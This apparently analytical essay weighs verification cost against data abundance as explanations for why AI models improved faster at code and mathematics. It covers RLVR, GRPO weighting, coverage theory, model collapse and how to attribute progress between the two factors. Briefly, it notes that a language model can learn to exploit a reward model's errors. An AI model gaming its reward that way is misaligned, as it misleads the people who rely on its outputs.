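# Verification cost and data abundance as explanations of uneven AI progress

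## The two explanations and who holds them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved much faster at programming and mathematics than at most other work. Andrej Karpathy (2026), who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, described this gap to company founders in an April 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*. He said that Claude Opus 4.7, then among the strongest models, could restructure a program of 100,000 lines or find unknown security holes. Yet he also said that state-of-the-art models advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car. He dated the change in programming to December 2025, when he noticed that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected a model's code.

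These are one programmer's impressions, and a trick question about a car wash measures very little. But others report the same unevenness, which researchers call jaggedness. When Jack Morris wrote *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025, reprinted in Freethink), models had just scored 5% on the latest mathematical olympiad exam. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* recounts a Stanford talk in which the researcher Jason Wei described models as superhuman at competition mathematics but still poor at translating rare languages.

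There are two competing explanations for why AI is improving faster in code and mathematics than in other domains. The verification explanation is that a computer can easily check an answer, so a model can keep producing attempts and learn from the ones that pass. The data explanation is that people had already written a great deal of code and mathematics for models to train on. The first implies that the next domain to improve quickly will be one for which somebody builds an automatic check, while the second implies that it will be one for which somebody collects or writes a lot of good text.

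### How a language model is made

Both accounts refer to particular stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimise the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens before it) over the whole text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes this objective as literally matching the empirical distribution of the data. The model is therefore trained to resemble the text, including its common mistakes, and to be correct only insofar as the text is correct. A model's pretraining exposure to a domain is the amount of text about that domain in its pretraining data.

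Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a narrower, higher-quality selection of text. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can add worked solutions at this stage. The result is a base model.

The later stages train the model on its own answers. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) lists the recipe that all the laboratories used at the start of 2025: pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (more imitation, but of example answers), then reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people rate answers, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

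During 2025, laboratories added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to model training. In RLVR, a procedure called a verifier scores the model's answers without a human judging each one. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the verifier could be a test suite of six lists with known medians, including one of even length, where careless programs go wrong. The model writes sixteen programs, and the computer runs them all in about a second. Five get every list right and receive a reward of 1, and the other eleven receive 0. In a simple form of the method, each program's weight is its reward minus the group's average, which is 5/16, or about 0.31. The five good programs therefore get a weight of +0.69 each and the eleven bad ones −0.31. Training makes the tokens of the good programs more likely and those of the bad ones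 less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all sixteen had failed, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, which hints at a limit on what a model can learn from checked attempts.

Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct, so the problem in this example counts as solved at k = 16 although fewer than a third of the attempts succeeded. The model's programs are synthetic data, which are training examples that a model or another program produced. Self-training is training a model on its own outputs, usually after a filter removes the bad ones. Verification cost is the money, time and error involved in finding out whether one attempt is right, which is close to nothing here.

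Mathematics has two kinds of verifiers: answer keys for problems with a single final answer, and proof checkers such as Lean for proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a computer confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Someone first has to write the problem in Lean, and machine translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language is called autoformalization. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes coding tasks, which can come with their own tests, from competition problems, which can be checked only with privileged information, the true answer. A person usually had to supply that answer.

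In a passage of his review that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy writes that training with verifiers led models to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies, in ways that look like reasoning to people. Much of the disagreement between the two explanations is over whether the training created these habits or drew them out of the base model.

### The verification account

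Jason Wei helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and now works at Meta. His July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. For some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much work as producing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

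From this Wei derives his "verifier's law": how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He goes on to predict that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Verifiability in his sense has five parts:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
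4. Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions to one problem by how good they are.

A test suite that returns only pass or fail seems to miss the fifth condition, but Wei says of benchmarks that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous number. He also says that work done beforehand can make a task easier to verify. Once somebody has compiled an answer key or written test cases with good coverage, checking each new attempt is trivial.

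He argues that when the five conditions hold, a network can take many training steps and get a lot of signal from each, so it learns more. This is plausible and fits the median example, but his evidence for the law is weaker. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare against, and AI might have done just as well on those.

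The contrast from his Stanford talk has a similar weakness. In its post, Founder Collective gives Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, as its example of a rare language, and uses verifiability to explain why a model that solves olympiad problems fails at it. But Tlingit also has very little written text, and models translate well into French even though there is no exact verifier for that either.

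Karpathy reached nearly the same view from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, people instead specify an objective and use training to search for the program. The best predictor, in his account, is now whether a machine can score the result, because that determines how far an AI can practise. The practice environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt).

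"Resettable" has no counterpart on Wei's list, and it rules out many tasks. Everyone may eventually agree that a company merger failed, but nobody can rerun it a thousand times from the same starting point. For tasks that fail his conditions, Karpathy sees only generalization, which he describes as a matter of crossed fingers, and "weaker means like imitation" as routes to progress. He therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that need context and common sense. The data account differs from his in giving imitation more weight, because pretraining is imitation on an enormous scale.

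### The data account

In his essay, Morris matches each of four breakthroughs behind today's models with a source of data that it opened up. Deep neural networks took off in 2012 with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Transformers, the network design that Google proposed in 2017, opened up the text of the web. RLHF opened up human judgements of what good text is. Reasoning models, from 2024, learn from verifiers. Morris traces the underlying methods further back, the pretraining objective to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning to methods of 1992. He thinks that without the transformer, researchers would probably have found another way to learn from the web.

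Morris also cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer in hundreds of ways and ended up with a model that performed about as well on the same data. He takes this as a hint of an upper bound on what any model can learn from a given dataset. It is at most a hint, because swapping one design for the other made little difference but a third might still do better. Morris is also careful to present "nothing matters but data" as a theory that some people hold.

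Kevin Lu made a closely related case in his July 2025 essay *The Only Important Technology Is The Internet*. He argued that models could scale because of the internet's vast and varied text, and that the choice of architecture was secondary. The idea predates today's language models. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* proposed that cultivating good training sets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude compared with purely algorithmic advances.

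These essays are about AI progress as a whole, and none sets out to explain why AI got better at code than at, for instance, legal drafting. But their argument extends easily to that question. If a model can learn only what its data contains, it should be best where the data is richest, and programmers have published their work on a scale that few professions match. The data account also raises doubts about test scores. Where so much is online, the test problems may be online too, and a model can then score well because they were in its training data, which researchers call contamination.

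### Where the accounts run together

Morris's fourth source of data is verifiers, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. If a million checked attempts at coding problems count as more data, the verification account becomes part of the data account. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* also uses "data" this broadly. It divides shortages of data into quantity, quality and coverage, and its examples of data include reinforcement-learning environments for coding, which are tasks packaged with a means of scoring them. Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, argues that better reinforcement learning needs more data. He finds the current practice of building many environments at once messy and complicated, and would rather apply reinforcement learning to the text of the entire internet.

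If "data" includes the model's own checked attempts, the data account can hardly be false, but it no longer predicts which domain will progress first. The two accounts differ only if "data" means human-written text that the model trained on before reinforcement learning. Even then they overlap slightly, because people wrote the answer keys and many of the tests used to check the model's attempts.

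By 20 April 2026, Karpathy no longer treated verifiability as the whole explanation. Speaking that day at *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), the annual gathering of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called jaggedness "some kind of combination" of "verifiable" and "labs care". Laboratories build training environments for skills that are worth money, and he supposed that many checkable tasks had been left out of training because few customers would pay for them. Karpathy (2026) repeated the point in a post on X ten days later, writing that revenue dictates what laboratories include during reinforcement learning. He added that he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation.

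Karpathy's example of a laboratory's choice was chess. Models improved a lot at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people attributed this to general progress. Karpathy said it happened because somebody at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set. The example counts against his earlier view more strongly than he suggested. Chess was just as easy to check before GPT-4, since the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so if the story is right, the extra gain came from the data. But he told it from memory, as something he had seen on the internet, and gave no figures for the amount of data or the models' playing strength. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways other than its chess data.

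A formula has circulated since the talk: capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, a page of online notes, says Karpathy made it explicit at the event. It actually comes from Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a blog post whose text, he notes, an AI model generated from the video's transcript and his recent writings. He read it through and found no glaring mistakes, so he presumably accepts the gist, but that doesn't establish that he endorses multiplying the factors. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so the formula would make all four factors necessary, and he claimed nothing so definite on stage. Training attention and economic value also overlap, because he describes economic value as the reason laboratories give a capability their attention.

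A remark in the edited transcript in the same post again favours verification. Karpathy had tried to get models to simplify a small teaching program as far as possible, and they could not. He finds that their code generally works but is often bloated and full of copied passages, perhaps because reinforcement learning includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Tests check whether a program runs correctly, not whether it is pleasant to read, so within a single domain with plenty of data, models have improved at what the tests check. A defender of the data account could reply that a lot of published code is bloated too.

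Dave Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, grants that the volume of public code is part of why models program well, but calls it "mostly a surface answer". He gives more weight to the fact that a computer can compile a program, run the tests and return a clear signal, cheaply enough to repeat at scale. He contrasts this with production engineering, the work of keeping large software systems running. Changing the structure of a live database spread over many machines takes hours, and the same change can be right on a quiet day and catastrophic during a partial outage. Human ratings are a poor substitute for a verifier here because only the engineers on call can judge the work, and they are expensive and see only part of the system. Beckett argues that even with abundant training data, RLVR would lack an automated reward for this work.

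Beckett then argues that data can be scarce because checking is hard. Nobody builds large public collections of good rollout decisions, he says, because nobody has an easy way to label them. If this holds in general, comparing domains by how much text they have will partly measure how easy they are to check. But his own essay gives reasons to doubt that it does. He notes that open-source projects publish description, code and tests together, while production engineering has no standard format for publication, and companies keep their playbooks private to protect a competitive advantage and avoid helping attackers. That secrecy would keep the data scarce even if checking became easy. Data can also affect how hard checking is, since an answer key is human-written data that makes checking easy.

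### Strong and weak versions

Each account has a strong version, in which its factor alone is enough for fast progress, and a weak version, in which its factor matters more than the other. Wei's wording is strong, since he says AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve" and easy to check. The claim is bold if that phrase means possible in principle, but if it means possible for a model that already knows the subject from pretraining, the claim also relies on the data account. Karpathy's post of November 2025 makes a nearly as strong claim, but his talk five months later makes a weaker one. Beckett holds the weak version. He concludes that coding suits current AI mainly because it is verifiable, but also because it is widely published and well structured.

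The strong version of the data account is that "nothing matters but data", where "data" means only human-written text. Morris does not quite assert this, and he could not do so consistently, because he counts verifiers among his sources of data. The weak version allows that verifiers help, but holds that differences in pretraining exposure explain more of the gap between domains.

The two strong claims are compatible because fast progress can have more than one sufficient condition. They are also easier to refute than the weak claims. Slow progress in a domain where work is easy to check would refute the strong verification claim, provided that developers had seriously tried to train on that domain, and slow progress in a domain with plentiful text would refute the strong data claim. The weak claims contradict each other, but progress in programming and mathematics cannot show which is right,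 because both fields have plentiful text and work that is easy to check.

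## What observations could tell the two explanations apart

Programming and mathematics have both plentiful text and work that is easy to check. This is partly an accident, but developers also deliberately add text on a subject before training a model against a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as a stage, typically of 100 to 500 billion tokens, that gives extra weight to mathematics and code to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In the recipe for MiMo, a family of models from Xiaomi, those subjects rose to 70% of the mixture.

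Board games can't separate the two accounts either. An essay in the newsletter The Sequence argues that mathematics, code and board games score high on every favourable property, while computer use, robotics and open-ended knowledge work are usually strong on only one or two. The latter domains are more useful for comparing the accounts, which can lead to different predictions about them.

### Four kinds of domain

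The table sorts domains by how hard it is to check an answer and how much human-written text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to other domains.

| | Rich in text | Scarce in text |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | Python programming. Verification account: fast. Data account: fast. | Rare programming languages, or proofs in Lean. Verification account: fast. Data account: slow. |
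| **Costly to check** | Fiction, or translation between major languages. Verification account: slow. Data account: fast. | Production engineering. Verification account: slow. Data account: slow. |

Progress in Python and production engineering can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but it could count against both. If models improved quickly at production engineering before anyone had collected text or built a check for it, some third factor would have to be responsible.

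Comparing progress in rare programming languages and fiction could help separate the two explanations, because code in rare languages is easy to check but scarce, while fiction is abundant but hard to check. Fast progress only in the rare languages would favour the verification account, and only in fiction, the data account. If models improved quickly at both, either factor would be enough for fast progress. If they improved quickly at neither but continued to improve quickly at Python, fast progress would seem to require both factors.

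Real domains are harder to sort than the table suggests. Kim's distinction implies that competition problems belong in the top row only once somebody has supplied the answers. A domain can also have plenty of text that leaves out the part of the work that matters. Forethought notes that code is abundant while demonstrations of good research taste are much rarer. Similarly, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show how anyone built them.

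One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare tasks within a single domain. Beckett says that AI tools for production engineering have made progress first on work with a testable or numeric result, such as forecasting capacity or checking configuration files for errors, and less progress on running the response to an outage from start to finish. If text is equally scarce for all these tasks, his observation favours the verification account. But he reports no measurements, and there is probably more public text on configuration files than on how a particular company handled an outage.

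### Level and rate

"Fast progress" can mean that a model is good at something or that it is improving quickly, and each account may be right about one of these. Karpathy's November 2025 claim that verifiable tasks "progress rapidly" while many others lag is about the rate of improvement. Morris's suggestion that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it is about the level of performance. Pretraining text could determine how well a model performs before reinforcement learning starts, and a verifier could determine how quickly it improves from there. A model that translates well and proves theorems badly might then improve faster at proving theorems.

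The division isn't strict, since a laboratory that keeps adding text can also keep raising a score. But it means that a test of the two explanations must measure, for each domain, at least the base model's score and the gain from a fixed amount of further training. The base model's score must also be low enough to leave room for improvement, because a model that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, however good the verifier is.

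The measured rate of progress also depends on the scale. If the success rate in one domain rises from 2% to 4%, it doubles but gains only two points. If the success rate in another rises from 80% to 90%, it gains ten points and the errors halve, but the success rate increases by only one-eighth. A researcher who picks the scale after seeing the results can make either domain appear to improve faster.

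The choice of baseline can matter just as much, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found in studying how much more efficiently models now learn from a given amount of computing power. The LSTM, an older network design, needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If a laboratory trained the same transformer with more computing power each year, its methods would therefore seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, but not when measured against the previous year's transformer. Comparisons between domains have a similar weakness if one domain's baseline is a base model and the other's is a model that has already had some reinforcement learning.

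### Why there is no single share

It may be a mistake to ask what share of the progress each factor explains. Suppose a developer trains four models that differ only in whether they are trained on plenty of text about a domain and whether they are then trained against a verifier. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| | No verifier | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Little text** | 5 | 10 |
| **Plenty of text** | 30 | 80 |

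Adding both the text and the verifier raises the score by 75 points, from 5 to 80. If the developer adds the text first, the score rises 25 points to 30, and the verifier then adds the other 50. If the developer adds the verifier first, the score rises only 5 points to 10, and the text then adds the other 70. The verifier's share of the gain is therefore two thirds when it is added second and one fifteenth when it is added first, though the four scores are the same.

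The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both factors are present. Data alone adds 25 points and the verifier alone adds 5, so the interaction accounts for the other 45 of the 75 points. Whichever factor is added last gets credit for all 45.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty. In *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021) ask how much of the warmth of the Pliocene came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. The oceans in that period, about three million years ago, were some 2.5 to 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Researchers can change either the carbon dioxide or the ice first in a climate model. Lunt and colleagues call the two orders equally valid, although they generally give different answers. One remedy is to average over both orders. In the invented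 example, this credits data with (25 + 70) / 2 = 47.5 points and the verifier with (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5, which add up to the full 75.

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) proves that, for any number of factors, this averaging gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The rule splits each interaction equally among the factors involved. Here each factor gets 22.5 points of the 45-point interaction, on top of what it adds alone.

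An equal split is fair in a sense, but it is a convention and doesn't predict how much a verifier would help. In the invented example, the split assigns the verifier 27.5 points, but a developer with little text would gain 5 points from one and a developer with plenty of text would gain 50.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) illustrates the general point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

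The same problem arises if the factors multiply, as in the formula in Karpathy's AI-written summary. Suppose that text multiplies a starting score of 5 by six and the verifier doubles the result, for a final score of 60. The verifier adds 30 points if it comes last and 5 if it comes first. On a logarithmic scale, each factor's share would be the same in either order, because the scale turns multiplication into addition, but ability need not be measured that way. Improvements can also produce less together than their separate gains would predict. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to network design and training, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Text and verifiers could overlap like this if worked solutions teach the same habits that reinforcement learning would have taught.

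This matters for interpreting real experiments, because developers nearly always train on text first. Researchers who compare a model before and after reinforcement learning measure the step from 30 to 80 and attribute the whole interaction to the verifier. If they instead apply the same reinforcement learning to two base models trained on different text, they measure the step from 10 to 80 and attribute the interaction to data. Both could be competent studies of the same four models, so it is safer to report all four scores.

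Statistical studies across many domains usually measure how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for, and Lewontin shows that this share depends on which cases are in the sample. If a study covers only Python, Java and JavaScript, differences in the amount of text may explain almost none of the variation, even if a model trained on no code would fail at all three. Northcott later extended the criticism, arguing that this kind of analysis is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

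Averaging over orders doesn't solve the problem when the factors are correlated. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives a case in which a variable doesn't affect the outcome but still receives a positive Shapley share because it is correlated with one that does. If verifiers caused all the progress, and domains where answers are easy to check also tended to have more text, this method would attribute some of the progress to text. The invented experiment avoids this because the developer sets each factor separately.

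### Other causes of the same pattern

Even a domain from an informative cell can mislead, because what is hard to check is also hard to measure. Progress in fiction may look slow partly because some of it goes unnoticed. Readers disagree about stories, so their ratings are noisy and can hide a modest improvement. Once a model writes better than the raters can judge, their ratings may stop rising even if the writing keeps improving. Wei remarked that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which suggests that many such improvements are never measured with a good test.

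The remedy is to pay experts to measure progress carefully, which is feasible because testing needs far fewer judgements than training. At an assumed $50 per judgement, a test with 500 judgements would cost $25,000, while scoring a million training attempts would cost $50 million. The experts should not know which model produced each piece of work, and they should grade programs by reading them, without running any tests. If they found progress in programming as slow as in fiction, then the gap usually seen between the two would be partly due to how people measure progress.

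Investment is harder to control for, because laboratories buy both verifiers and training data for commercially valuable skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. A jump in AI's financial modelling ability could therefore come from the verifiers, the demonstrations or the larger budget.

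A controlled experiment removes this confounder if every condition gets the same computing power, number of training steps and tuning effort. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has a useful design here because it crosses the type of task (checkable or open-ended) with the type of reward (a verifier or a reward model). A researcher studying released models would need to know what each laboratory had spent on each domain, or else look for domains that the laboratories had neglected about equally.

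A verifier also produces data. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* argues that adding generated text to pretraining helps only if some signal of quality is used to filter it. For code, tests provide that signal, and a developer can add the programs that pass to the next model's pretraining text. A researcher who then measured that model's pretraining exposure would find abundant code, and might count it as evidence for the data explanation even though a verifier had helped produce it.

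To prevent this, researchers can use only pretraining text from before verifiers came into wide use, or train small models on text whose origin they know. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a controlled set-up of this kind, varying the pretraining exposure before applying reinforcement learning. Answer keys create the opposite problem because they are themselves human-written data. A developer could train two models on the same problems and answers as text, then train one further by scoring its attempts against the answers and give the other an equal amount of further training without scoring. Any difference between the models would then come from the scoring.

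Training in one domain can improve performance in another. Toner asks in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* how far gains in automatically graded areas will spill over into other tasks. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at drafting contracts, drafting would seem to have improved without a verifier, and comparing the two domains would understate the effect of verifiers. To measure the spillover, a developer could take two copies of one base model, train only one against a mathematics verifier, and have lawyers grade contracts from both.

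## What theory says a verifier can add

A verifier scores a model's attempts but doesn't write them, so how much the model can learn from the verifier depends on how often the model already succeeds. If each attempt at a problem passes independently with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one verified solution, which is 10 attempts when p is 0.1 and 100,000 when p is 0.00001. Even when checking an attempt costs almost nothing, the developer still pays for the compute to generate every attempt, including the failures.

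Training also wastes steps when successes are rare. The usual algorithm for RLVR, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It weights attempts as in the median example, but also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If five of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of about 1.5. If only one passes, it gets about 3.9, so rarer successes count for more. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of learning from all-failure groups as a critical failure mode of RLVR.

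The model therefore learns from a problem only if the group contains both successes and failures. All G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this chance for groups of 16.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Average attempts per success | Chance of a mixed group | Information per result |
|---|---|---|---|
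| 0.5 | 2 | 0.99997 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.011 bits |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.00016 | 0.00018 bits |

The last column is the entropy of a pass-or-fail result, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It measures how much somebody who already knows p learns from one result, on average. At p = 0.001, a failure is almost certain, so they learn almost nothing from seeing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares RLVR to estimating rare events. RLVR's rewards are less noisy than human ratings, but positive ones may be very rare.

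The same measure allows a comparison with human-written text. At p = 0.001, a thousand checked attempts carry about 11 bits in total. A single human-written solution carries at least 10, because the model would have produced that exact text with probability at most 0.001, and −log₂ 0.001 is about 10. One human solution therefore carries roughly as much information as a thousand checked attempts, though at p = 0.5 it may carry only as much as one. The comparison is crude, since many of the bits in a human solution concern its wording rather than its mathematics. Still, it suggests that human text is most valuable on problems the model almost never solves, and a verifier on those the model solves some of the time.

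The chance p that an attempt is correct falls quickly as solutions get longer. If a solution takes 20 correct decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, p is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If more pretraining text raised the chance per decision to 90%, p would be 0.12, and the model would need about eight attempts on average to produce a correct solution. A verifier that is nearly useless at 50% accuracy per decision would therefore be very useful at 90%.

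Strictly speaking, p is never zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax, the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every possible text some probability. But if correct solutions have a total probability s, the chance that at least one appears in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is tiny when s is far below 1/n. So in practice a verifier can select only from what the model produces in the number of attempts a developer can pay for.

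### The gap between generating and verifying

How much selection helps also depends on how good the verifier is. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the average score of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score before. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 24 right ones and 14 wrong ones. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 33 points. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 70 points, and one that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would give zero.

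Training the model to imitate the answers the verifier accepts makes the gain from selecting them permanent, except for whatever the model fails to learn. Song and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs answers that vary in quality, a verifier that can tell which are better, and a model that can learn to imitate the better ones.

The experiments had base models judge their own answers without a test suite or an answer key. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering by its own judgement added less than one percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has no separate way to check it. Filtering with an answer key would raise accuracy on questions the model sometimes gets right, but training on those questions probably wouldn't teach it the answers to unrelated ones. Trivia may therefore be a domain where answers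 are easy to check but a verifier still adds little.

The results for sudoku, Wei's example of a task that is easy to check, were more surprising. On 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from checking their own work. The largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%, while the gains for the three smaller ones were close to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that during pretraining most models saw examples of people checking mathematics but not checking sudokus. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, a model's ability to check work depends partly on its training data. A short program that checks sudokus would remove that dependence, but it wouldn't make a weak model find solutions more often. The smallest Qwen-2 model solved 0.66% of the puzzles, or about one attempt in 150.

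When the models repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, as one would expect if the cycle adds no new information. An outside verifier supplies new information with each score, so this result doesn't show that RLVR must stall as quickly.

### Sharpening and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can gain from its own judgement because it can contain a good answer that it rarely produces. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing cannot create information that wasn't in the input. Calculating the probability a model assigns to a given response is easy, but finding its most probable response can be computationally very hard. Sharpening is their term for training that moves the model's probability onto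 the responses it already rates highest.

The cost of sharpening depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to those responses. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts x of 1 / π(y\*(x) | x),

where π is the base model and y\*(x) is its most probable response to x. This is the average of 1/p again, with "top-rated response" in place of "verified solution". Difficult prompts dominate the average. If the model needs two attempts on half the prompts and 1,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

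They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The number also grows as the class of models under consideration gets larger and the tolerated error gets smaller. Sampling many responses, keeping the top-rated one and training on it comes close to this lower bound if the new model can represent the distribution of those selected responses.

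The theorem is about the answers to which a model assigns the highest probability, and these can be wrong. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a small transformer predicted the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, and its first choice was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. Selecting the most probable of 50 candidates gave an accuracy of 19.2%, but at least one of the 50 was accurate in 60.4% of cases. Sharpening would have gained nothing on this task, while an outside verifier could have tripled the accuracy by supplying information that the model's own probabilities lack.

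The lower bound also does not rule out cleverer methods. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can succeed without good coverage if the class of models has a helpful structure. It is unclear how often real language models have this structure.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, connect coverage to the first training stage. They study a learner that copies a demonstrator and then improves through practice, as robots and language models do. In their simplest setting, the learner takes each action as often as it saw the demonstrator take it in the same situation, so it never tries an action that it didn't see there. They construct tasks in which too small a set of demonstrations leaves out a necessary action at least half the time. No amount of practice with the copied behaviour can then make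 up for the omission. A language model would give the missing action a nonzero probability, but it might be too small to matter.

The proposed remedy is to train the learner to spread its choices more widely wherever it has few demonstrations. This improves coverage with the same data and without making the learner worse before practice begins. Coverage therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as how much text it is trained on, which slightly complicates the data account.

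Even when successes are common, training on them can teach a model the wrong method. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a verifier that checks only the final answer. For each intermediate step, they divide the chance of passing if the model takes the step by the chance if it doesn't. Training makes the step more common if this ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. For example, a model might either set up an equation for a word problem or guess a small whole number. If it is bad at algebra, it might pass only 5% of the time with the equation but 20% of the time by guessing. The ratio for setting up the equation is then 0.25, so training teaches the model to guess. With the same problems and verifier, a base model that finished the algebra correctly 60% of the time would have a ratio of 3 and would learn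 to use equations.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the whole correct chain when the correct step has a clear advantage at every point, and that the number of updates grows only with the square of the chain's length. But they assume that the model already has each skill and only needs to choose between them. They also assume that it keeps trying each problem until an attempt passes, so their count of updates leaves out the average of 1/p attempts needed for each success, where p is the chance that an attempt passes.

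### Training on unchecked and badly checked answers

Without any filter, training a model on its own output can make it worse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls model collapse. Rare kinds of content disappear first. If one document in 1,000 contains a certain kind of argument and a developer samples 1,000 documents to train the next model, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none contains it. A model that copied such a sample exactly would never produce the argument, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

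Their main theorem is about repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous bell curve. With a fixed sample size, the curve's spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. The theorem assumes that each generation learns only from the one before it, a condition developers can avoid by keeping some human text in the training data. In an experiment with a small language model, mixing in 10% of the original data kept the degradation minor.

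A correct solution to a hard problem is rare by definition, so unfiltered self-training tends to lose exactly the outputs that a verifier would have selected. Feng and colleagues ask how accurate the verifier must be to prevent this. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − e)φ > eψ, which is the same as

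e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

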